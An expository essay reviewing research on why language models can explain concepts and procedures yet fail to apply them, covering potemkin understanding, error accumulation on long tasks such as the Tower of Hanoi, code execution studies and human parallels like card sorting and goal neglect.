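Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one. A correct definition rules out this misunderstanding. If it also rules out every other way that people misunderstand haikus, it is a keystone, which is why a short exam can test a person's grasp of a concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept, and each case it then gets wrong is a *potemkin*. Exams built for people would be valid for models if models could misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do.

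The definition of understanding is very demanding, because f = f\* means being right about every string. Suppose a person defines a haiku correctly and then miscounts the syllables in one line. Either that person has the wrong interpretation, in which case defining a haiku correctly was not a keystone, or the miscount isn't part of the interpretation. If a slip is excused in a person, it should be excused in a model too. But the potemkin rate counts every wrong answer as a failure to understand.

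Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples as genuine or not, generate examples under added constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. When the definition was correct, the potemkin rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. The conference version gives an overall classifying rate of 0.44, but its rates for the individual models are the same as in the other version and average about 0.55.

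Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled only the classifying rate to allow for guessing, by doubling the error:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27.5% of the questions wrong. The doubling makes sense if a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. A model that knows a share k of the answers then gets (1 − k)/2 wrong, and twice that is the share it did not know. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* suggests that the doubling was meant to inflate the numbers, and halves all three rates. Only the 0.55 should be halved, because the 0.40 for generating and the 0.40 for editing were already plain error rates.

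The rates differ greatly between subjects. The table gives the share of wrong answers after a correct definition, averaged over the seven models, with the doubling removed from the classifying rates.

| | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 27% | 21% | 35% |
| Generate | 40% | 71% | 16% |
| Edit | 34% | 42% | 29% |

With psychological biases, the models produced good examples but had more trouble recognising them, which fits the Generative AI Paradox. The game theory results run against it, because there the models recognised examples fairly well but were bad at producing them.

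The tasks themselves could explain much of this. In game theory, a model might have to build a game whose equilibrium has a player choose an action with a prescribed probability, and a program checked the result. One constraint was impossible to meet if read literally, because it required every payoff in a symmetric game to be unique, even across the two players, and players who choose the same action in such a game get the same payoff. For the biases, models had to decide whether the writers of Reddit posts showed, for example, catastrophizing. The majority view of three psychologists counted as correct, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

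Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether one definition is too weak a keystone. They simulated stricter keystones that also required up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 to 0.40 in the conference version. This standard is demanding, since someone who is right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

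### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or several conflicting ideas. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. They then asked each model, in separate queries, whether each of its examples was genuine. The *incoherence score* is twice the share of contradictions, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than chance.

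GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, which means they contradicted themselves about 30% of the time. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than a coin toss. Two reasoning models were far more consistent: OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04, which means they contradicted themselves about 2% of the time. The average was 0.22.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins reflect incoherence as well as wrong ideas. Incoherence can explain little of DeepSeek-R1's failure, since the model almost never contradicted itself but still had potemkin rates of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.52. Its own examples may have been easier to classify than the benchmark's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least consistent models but had the lowest error rates for generating and editing. A model's consistency about a concept is therefore a poor guide to how well it uses the concept.

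A second, automated test gave the reasoning models much worse scores. When a model answered a question from a standard benchmark correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and then grade its answers. In one example, a model wrote a question about two people, one whose great-grandfather was the brother of the other's great-grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, double the raw rate of 31%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.50 and o3-mini 0.66.

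Mancoridis and colleagues call these rates lower bounds because a model may also accept its own wrong answers without anyone noticing. But they are lower bounds on errors of any kind, including those that don't come from misunderstanding the concept. The models had instructions to accept an answer only if all the reasoning was correct, so a small slip was enough for a rejection. One question raised in the LessWrong post is why reasoning models improved so much on incoherence but not on this test. Each model wrote its own questions, so one possible explanation is that the better models wrote harder ones.

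### Results from newer models

Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these two studies, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. As of October 2026, no one seems to have repeated either study on the same items with current models. More recent evidence comes from different tasks and is mixed.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), six newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged answers with 94.8% to 100% accuracy when given a basic prompt. A longer prompt lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3%, so the wording of a prompt alone can make a model look much worse at judging. High judging scores don't settle the paradox, because it depends on how well people who generate equally well would judge.

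Other tests still find weak recognition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which models had to tell correct definitions of technical terms from falsified ones. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions, and the next best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 37.8%. These results do not necessarily mean that models fail to recognise the kind of text they write every day. When GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering, its reasoning was usually sound, and it rejected correct definitions because it demanded more than they needed to contain, which is a different fault from not knowing what the terms mean.

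Results from a legal exam are closer to potemkins. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took the Polish test for members of the national board that hears procurement appeals. They could recall and quote legal norms but applied them poorly to particular disputes. Factual correctness averaged 72%, while accuracy in legal reasoning was below 40%. The two figures come from different questions, so they do not measure how often a model knew a norm but misapplied it.

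### Whether people understand first

Both arguments rest on a claim about people. For potemkins, the claim is that people who can define a concept can use it, but no human group took the test. Economics students wrote the game theory examples, psychologists labelled the Reddit posts and graded some of the answers, and Mancoridis and colleagues graded the definitions themselves. To show that the tasks were not too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues give selected mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. These examples show that some of the models' errors are strange, but they can't show how many ordinary errors people would make on the same questions.

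People would probably make many errors on some of the concepts. Many readers can define a Shakespearean sonnet, but few could write one about gratitude in iambic pentameter, using the word "gravity" and no adjectives, a combination the benchmark's constraints allowed. The LessWrong post makes the related point that students memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. The post's guess is still that people would make fewer errors than the models did. That may well be right, but the comparison needs a measured human error rate.

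West and colleagues claim only that people need basic understanding before they can produce expert-level work, and they cite research on expertise in support. The way children learn to count is evidence against any broader rule that understanding comes first. The psychologist Karen Wynn reported in 1990 that many two- and three-year-olds can recite the number words in order while pointing to objects one by one. When she asked such children for three toys, many just grabbed a handful. In a later study, she followed children over several months and found that they learned the meanings of the first few number words one at a time, well before they grasped that the last word of a count gives the number of objects.

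These children produce a correct sequence before they understand what it is for, as West and colleagues expect of models. The sequence is short and memorised, so it is not expert work and does not contradict the narrower premise. Wynn also found that the children already knew that number words refer to particular numbers, though not which ones. Still, her results make it hard to argue that only machines can generate something before they understand it. Children can also have an explain-execute gap, as when they state a sorting rule and then fail to follow it.

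### Why both explaining and executing count as generating

The Generative AI Paradox compares generation (g) with understanding (u), so its hypothesis does not predict which of two kinds of generation will fail. A model generates both its explanation of long multiplication and its answer to 62 × 79, so explaining and executing both belong under g. The hypothesis would seem to support the reversed gap if executing counted as understanding instead, because a model could then explain long multiplication fluently without the understanding needed to multiply.

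Understanding could instead mean recognising a correct result, as it does in West and colleagues' tests. The hypothesis would then predict that a model is worse than a comparable person at telling correct multiplication answers from wrong ones. That could be true of a model that multiplies well but false of one that multiplies badly and checks carefully. GPT-4o defined the rhyme scheme, failed to follow it and then recognised that the words did not rhyme, which is nearly the reverse of producing good work one cannot judge.

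This view predicts that execution will fail only if we also assume that models generate less reliably when the output must be exact. GPT-4 wrote open-ended stories well but struggled to put given words in given positions. The models in the potemkin study often succeeded when they had to invent an example of a bias, but often failed to build a payoff matrix to specification. Explaining long multiplication is like writing the stories because the wording is open, while getting the product right is like building the payoff matrix, only stricter. The assumption explains the reversed gap fairly well, but the explanation rests on how much variation each task allows and doesn't require that models lack understanding.

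Potemkins are closer to the explain-execute gap, because the tests check whether the same model can both define a concept and use it. But a definition often isn't a procedure. For example, "an argument with an implied premise" defines an enthymeme without giving any steps for writing one. When using a concept does take steps, as with an equilibrium that must have prescribed probabilities, the model has to do several lines of algebra after it has understood the question. It may fail because it misunderstood the concept or because it made a mistake in the algebra, and the potemkin rate doesn't distinguish between these failures.

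## The view that execution fails because of length and working space

Some researchers think that a model that explains a procedure correctly can usually carry out each step, but that a long execution gives it many chances to make a mistake, and it may not have enough room to write down its working. They think this is much like how people fail. People who know long division still get some divisions wrong, and they get more wrong in their heads than on paper, so a mistake does not have to mean that a skill is missing.

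The view also explains why execution should fail before explanation does. Explaining long multiplication takes the same few sentences whether the numbers have two digits or twenty, but longer numbers take more steps to multiply.

### Small error rates over many steps

The usual example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, its slips are independent and it never repairs one, then

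P(no slip in t moves) = pᵗ

A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right (p = 0.999) would solve the ten-disk puzzle (t = 1,023) only about 36% of the time. The table gives the chance of a faultless solution for other puzzle sizes and accuracies.

| | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 disks (31 moves) | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 disks (255 moves) | 8% | 77% | 97% |
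| 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for length. The number of steps a model can complete without a mistake, with probability s, is

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5, this comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A gain of less than one percentage point hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it can make the longest manageable task ten times longer.

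### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether slips behave like this. To measure execution alone, they gave the models both the knowledge and the plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

They first tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without intermediate steps. All but the two smallest had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that were just as accurate on a single turn.

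The error rate per turn rose as the task went on, so the slips were not independent. Wrong totals carried over from earlier turns did not cause the rise, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. To find the cause, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the record.

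They call this effect *self-conditioning*. It probably happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of wrong sums plausibly continues with another. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, so the comparison with a person's mental arithmetic is inexact.

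Switching on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models removed the effect. They were about as accurate at turn 100 after a record of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by reward may make these models less inclined to continue a pattern. Another possibility is that they work out each turn afresh because the record leaves out their earlier reasoning. Telling ordinary models to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

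A further experiment supports the claim about working space. The models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single reply. When they had to answer immediately, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100. Among the strongest reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If slips were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one slip in 10,000 steps.

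Adding numbers is a less demanding test than the Tower of Hanoi, where every move depends on the ones before it. The numbers can be added in any order, and a model can split the list into parts. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

### A formula for accumulated errors

If slips are not independent, pᵗ gives the wrong curve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) also found in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that a model with independent errors fitted their data poorly, and they derived a different formula. Their formula applies to repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as adding long numbers, where each step needs only a few of the tokens in the text.

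One explanation assumes that the real model behaves like an ideal transformer whose settings have been made slightly wrong. To add two numbers, the ideal model attends only to two digits and a carry at each step. The real model also gives a little weight to every irrelevant token, which pushes its output away from the correct token. If the push exceeds a threshold τ, the model writes a wrong token. The whole answer is right only if the push stays below τ at every step.

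Raju and Netrapalli split the largest push into q components, E₁ to E_q, one for each direction in which a plausible wrong token lies. They assume that each component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σc, where c is the length of the task. The accuracy is then

a(c) = P(E₁² + … + E_q² < τ²) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), where r = qσ²/τ²

γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. Only r, a noise rate, and q, the number of error directions, depend on the model and the prompt. The spread grows in proportion to c because the same faulty settings act on every token, so their effects add up. If the effects were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the spread would grow only with the square root of c.

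Under this formula, accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly. For one Tower of Hanoi task, Raju and Netrapalli fitted r = 0.000075 and q = 3.0 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy. These values give an accuracy of about 98% at 65 moves, 50% at 130 and 10% at 260. If every move had the same independent chance of error, and accuracy were also 50% at 130 moves, it would be 71% at 65 and 25% at 260.

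They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing a list, multiplying by a four-digit number and adding in binary. The formula fitted the results well in nearly every case, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers.

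Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Gemini 2.5 Pro used different methods to add numbers of different lengths, which would break their assumption of a single set of slightly wrong settings. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and prescribed seven steps: split each number into digits, reverse the digits, pair them up, add each pair, carry, reverse the result and join it up. The prompt also required the model to write out the result of every step. With this prompt, the model's accuracy followed the curve. This result supports their suspicion but does not prove it, since they did not observe which methods the model used before. It also suggests that the formula describes how models execute a fixed procedure, and that choosing a procedure is a separate source of error.

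The good fits are only moderate evidence that leaking attention causes the errors. Raju and Netrapalli fitted r and q separately for each model and task, and other curves with a plateau and a drop might fit as well. A version in which the spread grows with the square root of c fitted about equally well overall. They preferred the other version because its values of q were easier to interpret, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the seven-step addition q was 0.56, which makes little sense as a number of directions.

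Raju and Netrapalli got better evidence by changing the prompt. If models fail because attention picks up the wrong digits, labels should help, much as squared paper helps a child keep columns straight. The new prompt had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each number into a polynomial before multiplying, which labeled every digit with its place. On their fitted curves, the length at which Flash multiplied correctly half the time rose from about 8 digits to about 17. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 12 with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also changed the method of multiplying, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

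### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from long puzzles. They gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Performance did not improve even when the prompt included the algorithm and the models only had to follow it. The researchers concluded that the models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps.

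Giving a model an algorithm helps only if it lacked one. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models already had the plan, since they began with many correct moves, but failed to execute it. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the same thing happened in Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap places along a line. Both sides agree that the models fail at execution but disagree about whether this is a failure of reasoning.

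*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a widely noticed reply, blamed the tests, arguing that they did not separate reasoning from limits on output and that some of the puzzles were impossible. Its human author signs as Alex and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The objection about output length is valid for the largest puzzles. If a move takes about ten tokens, ten disks need roughly 10,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000 that the models could write. Twelve disks need about 41,000, but the prompt also told the models to list all the moves of any solution they considered while reasoning, and two full lists would not fit. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks.

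They also pointed out that the first wrong move came early, within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves for ten disks and around move 40 of 255 for eight. This rules out lack of room as the main cause at those sizes, but we would expect it from slips, because a model that slips once in 100 moves will make its first mistake after about 100 moves, however long the puzzle is.

A constant slip rate still does not fit the results. If the first slip typically came at move 40, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved it. The same model made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The size of the puzzle seems to affect accuracy from the start, perhaps because the model has to track more disks.

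Some critics attributed the failures to the randomness with which models pick tokens. Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, which then failed at eight disks. With randomness on, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. The errors therefore do not come mainly from random token selection. This agrees with Raju and Netrapalli's account, in which the error arises before the model picks a token.

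The impossible puzzles were in River Crossing, where actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases, but noted that most models failed on the three-pair version, which takes only 11 moves.

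As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were mostly far below their length limit. This doesn't fit an explanation based on slips or a shortage of room. The *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* takes it as a sign that models have some awareness of their own limits. A model that predicts it won't finish might stop early, as a person might when asked to write out a thousand moves. But the shorter reasoning could also come from training on problems that rarely need so much text.

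Raju and Netrapalli reran the Tower of Hanoi test, but always used ten disks and asked only for the first c moves, which separates the length of the task from the number of disks. They also numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. The prompt gave a simple rule for each move, in which the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counted from the right, determines which disk moves. Move 6, for example, is 110 in binary, and its last 1 is in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves.

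Accuracy still collapsed, which confirms Apple's finding that an algorithm in the prompt does not prevent failure. But the decline followed Raju and Netrapalli's curve, which they take as evidence that small errors accumulate rather than that reasoning suddenly breaks down. In their fit, accuracy fell to 50% at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37 for DeepSeek-R1. All the models in the dispute date from 2025 and developers have since released stronger ones, so the shape of the decline matters more than the lengths at which these models failed.

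### Following a procedure in text and running it as code

If models have the right procedure and only make mistakes in carrying it out, a computer should do much better with the same procedure. Researchers can test this by having a model write a program, then comparing the results when the model follows the program itself with the results when a computer runs it.

Models have been able to follow some procedures in text for years. In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) described 26 textbook algorithms, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, in plain language. GPT-4 executed all of them correctly on ten small inputs each, usually with no more than ten items. When the prompt gave Python code instead, GPT-4's average accuracy fell to 65.4%. The plain descriptions included instructions to print every intermediate value,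 so GPT-4 also used more working space with them.

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of reaching an answer. In the first, the model reasons in words and may not use code. In the second, it writes a Python program and then works through it in text to find its output. In the third, a computer runs that same program. The main results come from six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 40 kinds of algorithmic problem. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a sample of 350 problems.

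| | Reasons in words | Writes code and follows it in text | Computer runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all problems | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% (149 of 350) | 41.4% (145 of 350) | 54.0% (175 of 324) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% (174 of 330) | 73.4% (116 of 158) | 77.5% (107 of 138) |

For the six models, writing the procedure as code made almost no difference unless a computer ran the code. Tong and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from reliable execution. If a program that gives the right answer counts as a correct explanation, their data also provide an estimate of the explain-execute gap. The program was right in 48.8% of trials. In 33.1% of all trials, the program was right but the model got the wrong answer when it worked through the program itself. The gap is therefore 33.1 / 48.8, or about 68%. The reverse, where the program failed but the model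 got the right answer by working through it, happened in only 1.6% of trials.

This estimate probably overstates the gap. More than half of the computer's advantage comes from six kinds of problem that are very hard to solve by hand, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The programs could use standard libraries, including one made for such problems. A program that calls a ready-made solver does not state the steps, so a model that cannot work through it by hand has not failed to follow its own explanation. The simple arithmetic problems are a fairer test, and on those the computer still raised accuracy from 47.3% to 86.2%.

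Slips in execution also explain only part of the problem. In just over half of the trials, the programs gave the wrong answer or, much less often, failed to run. In those trials the models had usually failed to write down a correct procedure.

The results for the two stronger models are less clear. GPT-5.4 gained about 13 points when a computer ran its code, much less than the six models did. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are too incomplete to rank the routes, because they leave out most of the 350 problems, apparently because the researchers' software could not read the answers. The model seems to do well on both routes that use code, but if every missing answer counted as wrong, it would score 50% in words, 33% by following code in text and 31% with a computer, and the order would reverse.

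### Failures on short inputs

This view is weakest at explaining failures on short tasks. If errors build up over length, a model that can manage a hundred steps should almost never fail at ten or twenty. Raju and Netrapalli's formula also predicts close to perfect accuracy on short tasks.

Checker Jumping is a difficult case for this view. Shojaee and colleagues report that models collapsed on it with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, and that supplying the algorithm did not help. If "collapse" means an accuracy of 5%, the models made about 88% of these moves correctly. A model that solves 95% of five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, makes about 99.8% of its moves correctly. A checker move may involve more checking than a disk move, but slips per move can hardly explain so large a difference unless we know what makes one kind of move harder. Shojaee and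 colleagues suspect that models have seen fewer examples of some puzzles in training. The 11-move River Crossing puzzle is weaker evidence against the view, because the models had to find its solution as well as execute it.

Arithmetic raises a similar problem. Qwen3-8B got 23.7% of two-digit multiplications wrong even though the prompt included the method. If each multiplication takes about a dozen elementary steps, the model made about one error every 45 steps, on operations as easy as adding 5 and 4. Calling this a high error rate does not explain it, but an account of how models handle carries and partial products might.

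Some failures on short tasks also look too regular to be random slips. Accumulated noise should produce varied mistakes, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both chose 9.11 over 9.9 as the larger number, and models have often given the same wrong letter count for a single word. Shared errors suggest that something about the input causes them.

Defenders of the view can answer that a short task may require a long computation. Zheng and colleagues also tested four algorithms that need heavy calculation, some involving sines or exponentials, and GPT-4 scored 0% on all of them. It followed the steps in order but guessed the result of any calculation too long for the few tokens it used. This answer works for a sine, which takes many operations to compute by hand, but not for comparing 9.11 and 9.9, where the first digit after the decimal point shows which is larger.

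## The view that people show the same gap

People also explain procedures correctly and then fail to carry them out. Like Qwen3-8B, beginners, young children and some patients with brain damage can state a rule and then break it. They may be a fairer comparison for language models than the usual one with experts such as typists, who perform well but explain badly. On this view, explaining a procedure better than one performs it is not unique to machines, and a model that explains long multiplication but gets the product wrong may be at an early stage of learning it.

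In *Think with Skills*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) compare a model that has just read an expert's instructions to a medical student. The student may memorise detailed descriptions of surgical procedures, they write, and still need extensive clinical training before qualifying as a physician.

### Children who keep using the old sorting rule

Psychologists often test young children with a game called the Dimensional Change Card Sort. The experimenter sets out two trays, one marked with a blue rabbit and the other with a red boat, and hands the child cards that show red rabbits and blue boats. In the colour game, a red rabbit goes in the tray with the red boat. After a few cards, the experimenter announces the shape game, in which a red rabbit goes in the tray with the blue rabbit. The experimenter repeats the new rules before every card.

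*The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) reviews the research on this game. In the first study of the standard version, from 1995, every child sorted correctly before the switch. Afterwards, 65% of the children aged three to four failed, while 75% of the five-year-olds passed. In 89% of cases, a child got all five cards right or all five wrong.

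Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) tested whether children who kept using the old rule knew the new one by asking them where the boats and the rabbits went in the shape game. The children almost always pointed to the correct box. When the experimenter then told them to continue the shape game, nearly all of them went back to sorting by colour. In another experiment, the boxes belonged to Ernie and Big Bird, and the children had to name a box without using their hands. A child could say that rabbits went in Ernie's box in the shape game and, moments later, that a red rabbit went in Big Bird's.

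Munakata and Yerys (2001) objected that the question was easier than the task. "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" mentions only shape, but the card the child has to sort also has a colour. When the researchers asked about *red* trucks instead, the children often got the question wrong too, and the gap disappeared. An experiment with a puppet also suggests that the children did not fully know what to do. Children of this age who watched the puppet sort cards judged it right when it kept to the old rule and wrong when it switched as instructed. If they had known the right move but been unable to make it, they should have judged the puppet correctly.

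Tests of language models can have the same flaw. The numbers 9.11 and 9.9 may suggest software versions, while a general question about comparing decimals does not. But Claude Sonnet 4 still showed the gap when the questions matched, since it compared these same two numbers correctly while explaining the method. GPT-4o also differed from the children with the puppet, because it recognised that its own line did not rhyme.

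The children's difficulty seems to come from a conflict between rules. Zelazo and colleagues found that children aged three to four could usually follow four rules at once if no card called for two different responses. The children also usually managed to switch games when the second game used new colours and shapes. Card sorting is therefore a reasonable parallel for the decimal error, where the ordering of software versions may compete with the ordering of numbers, but a poor one for Qwen3-8B's mistake in adding 558 and 4340, where no other rule was competing with addition.

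Slightly younger children fail even without a conflict. In *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action*, Zelazo and Reznick (1991) asked children to sort pictures of things found inside a house and things found outside it into two boxes. At 31 and 33½ months, children often knew that a snowman belongs outside, but they did worse at sorting the cards. At 36 months, they did equally well on knowledge and sorting. Poor memory does not seem to explain this, because children of about 32 months sorted no better with memory support. Zelazo and colleagues describe a later experiment in which the experimenter repeated the rule, told the child that the pictured object goes outside, and gave stickers for correct answers. Children of this age still could not sort the ten cards systematically.

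This is closer to a model that fails when the steps are in its prompt. However, the children had shown only that they knew facts about snowmen and telephones, which is less than explaining the sorting rule. In the card game, too, the experimenter supplied the rule and the child only had to apply it to a simple question. The studies show that children can fail to use what they know, but a two-year-old who knows where snowmen belong has explained far less than a model that describes long multiplication.

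### Adults who repeat an instruction and ignore it

Damage to the frontal lobes can produce a clearer gap between stating and doing. Duncan and Baddeley recount two examples in *The central executive component of working memory*. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not try to raise it. Baddeley had described a patient who was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once, and when someone pointed out the mistake, he agreed that he was not supposed to cut and carried on.

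Such observations were occasional and hard to predict, so Duncan and Baddeley designed a task to produce the failure more often. Thirteen pairs of letters or digits appeared side by side on a screen, each for a fifth of a second with an equal pause after it. Participants had to read aloud the letters on one side and ignore the digits. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appeared. A plus meant to watch the right side for the rest of the trial, and a minus meant to watch the left.

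The experimenters asked 90 adults, whose average age was 41, what the signs meant and repeated the rule until each answered correctly. They also left a paper marked PLUS on the right of the table and one marked MINUS on the left. In the first 12 trials, 15 people ignored the sign altogether, and 14 of them stayed on the side where they had started. At the end, all 90 could still state the rule. If every participant counts as having explained the rule correctly, the gap is 15 out of 90, or about 17%. Of seven patients with damage mainly to the frontal lobes, five failed the same test.

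The people who ignored the sign were able to follow it. Duncan and Baddeley had everyone repeat the rule after the first block and questioned half of them after each later trial, and seven of the 15 soon began to respond correctly. In a second group, of 41 people aged 60 to 70, the experimenter eventually pointed out each error and asked the person to correct it, and everyone then succeeded. Once people had responded to the sign, they very rarely ignored it again.

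Duncan, Emslie and colleagues named this phenomenon *goal neglect* in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (1996). It means disregarding a requirement despite having understood and remembered it. It is more likely when a task is new, gives little feedback about errors and has several requirements at once. The number and order of instructions may also matter. In one of Duncan and Baddeley's experiments, participants did a task with letters and also had to press a key when a dot appeared. Those who heard about the dots after the letters missed an average of 6.6 early dots in the first block, compared with 3.2 for those who heard about the dots first. The groups were small, and Duncan and Baddeley wanted the result repeated.

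Verbal knowledge gave little protection against failure. Among the older participants, failure correlated at 0.54 with errors on a test of novel problem-solving, but at only 0.05 with scores on a vocabulary test. Language models have enormous vocabularies, but they also solve many new problems, so they are only partly comparable to the participants who failed.

Goal neglect is the best human evidence for this view, because the adults could state the whole rule and were able to follow it. A participant who neglects the plus sign makes no attempt to respond to it, which resembles a model overlooking one instruction in a long prompt. Goal neglect is less like the multiplication errors, where the model attempted every step and got one wrong.

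### From stated rules to fast routines

In the 1960s the American psychologist Paul Fitts divided skill learning into three stages, a theory that explains why beginners should be able to say more than they can do. In the cognitive stage, a learner thinks through the instructions and often recites them. In the associative stage, the learner removes errors and joins the parts more smoothly. In the autonomous stage, the learner performs quickly and with little attention.

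John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a mechanism for these changes in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982). A beginner stores the instructions as facts and works out what each one requires on every attempt. This is slow and takes up much of the beginner's working memory. Practice produces rules that apply directly to the task, such as

IF the goal is to add a column and its digits are 5 and 4, THEN write 9

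Anderson called this change *knowledge compilation*, after the way a computer translates a program into a form it can run quickly. The learner builds the relevant facts into the rules instead of recalling them each time, and merges rules that regularly follow one another into one. Once the compiled rules work, the learner no longer has to put the steps into words and may gradually get worse at describing them.

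In the four-cell table, a learner starts in cell *b*, with a correct explanation and faulty execution. Practice moves the learner to cell *a*, where both are correct, and long practice may lead to cell *c*, where only the execution is correct. On this theory, a model that explains long multiplication correctly but makes mistakes when doing it looks like a beginner, and the expert typist is further along the same path.

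But people do not always follow this path. Typists who learned the Dvorak keyboard apparently never memorised it, and amnesic patients improved at mirror tracing without remembering their practice. Some theories reverse the order. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that children first master a procedure without being able to describe it, and then, through a series of internal changes, become able to state what they know. Zelazo and colleagues discuss her account as a possible explanation for the card-sorting results. If skill can come before explanation in people, a model's failure to execute what it explains does not show that it is on its way to becoming an expert.

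### What counts as practice for a model

A beginner who works slowly with pencil and paper can usually get an easy multiplication right, and models also do much better when they can write out their steps. But a beginner improves by repeating a task, whereas models without a reasoning mode got worse as they kept a running total in Sinha and colleagues' tests. A conversation normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, so practice in the ordinary sense has to happen during training.

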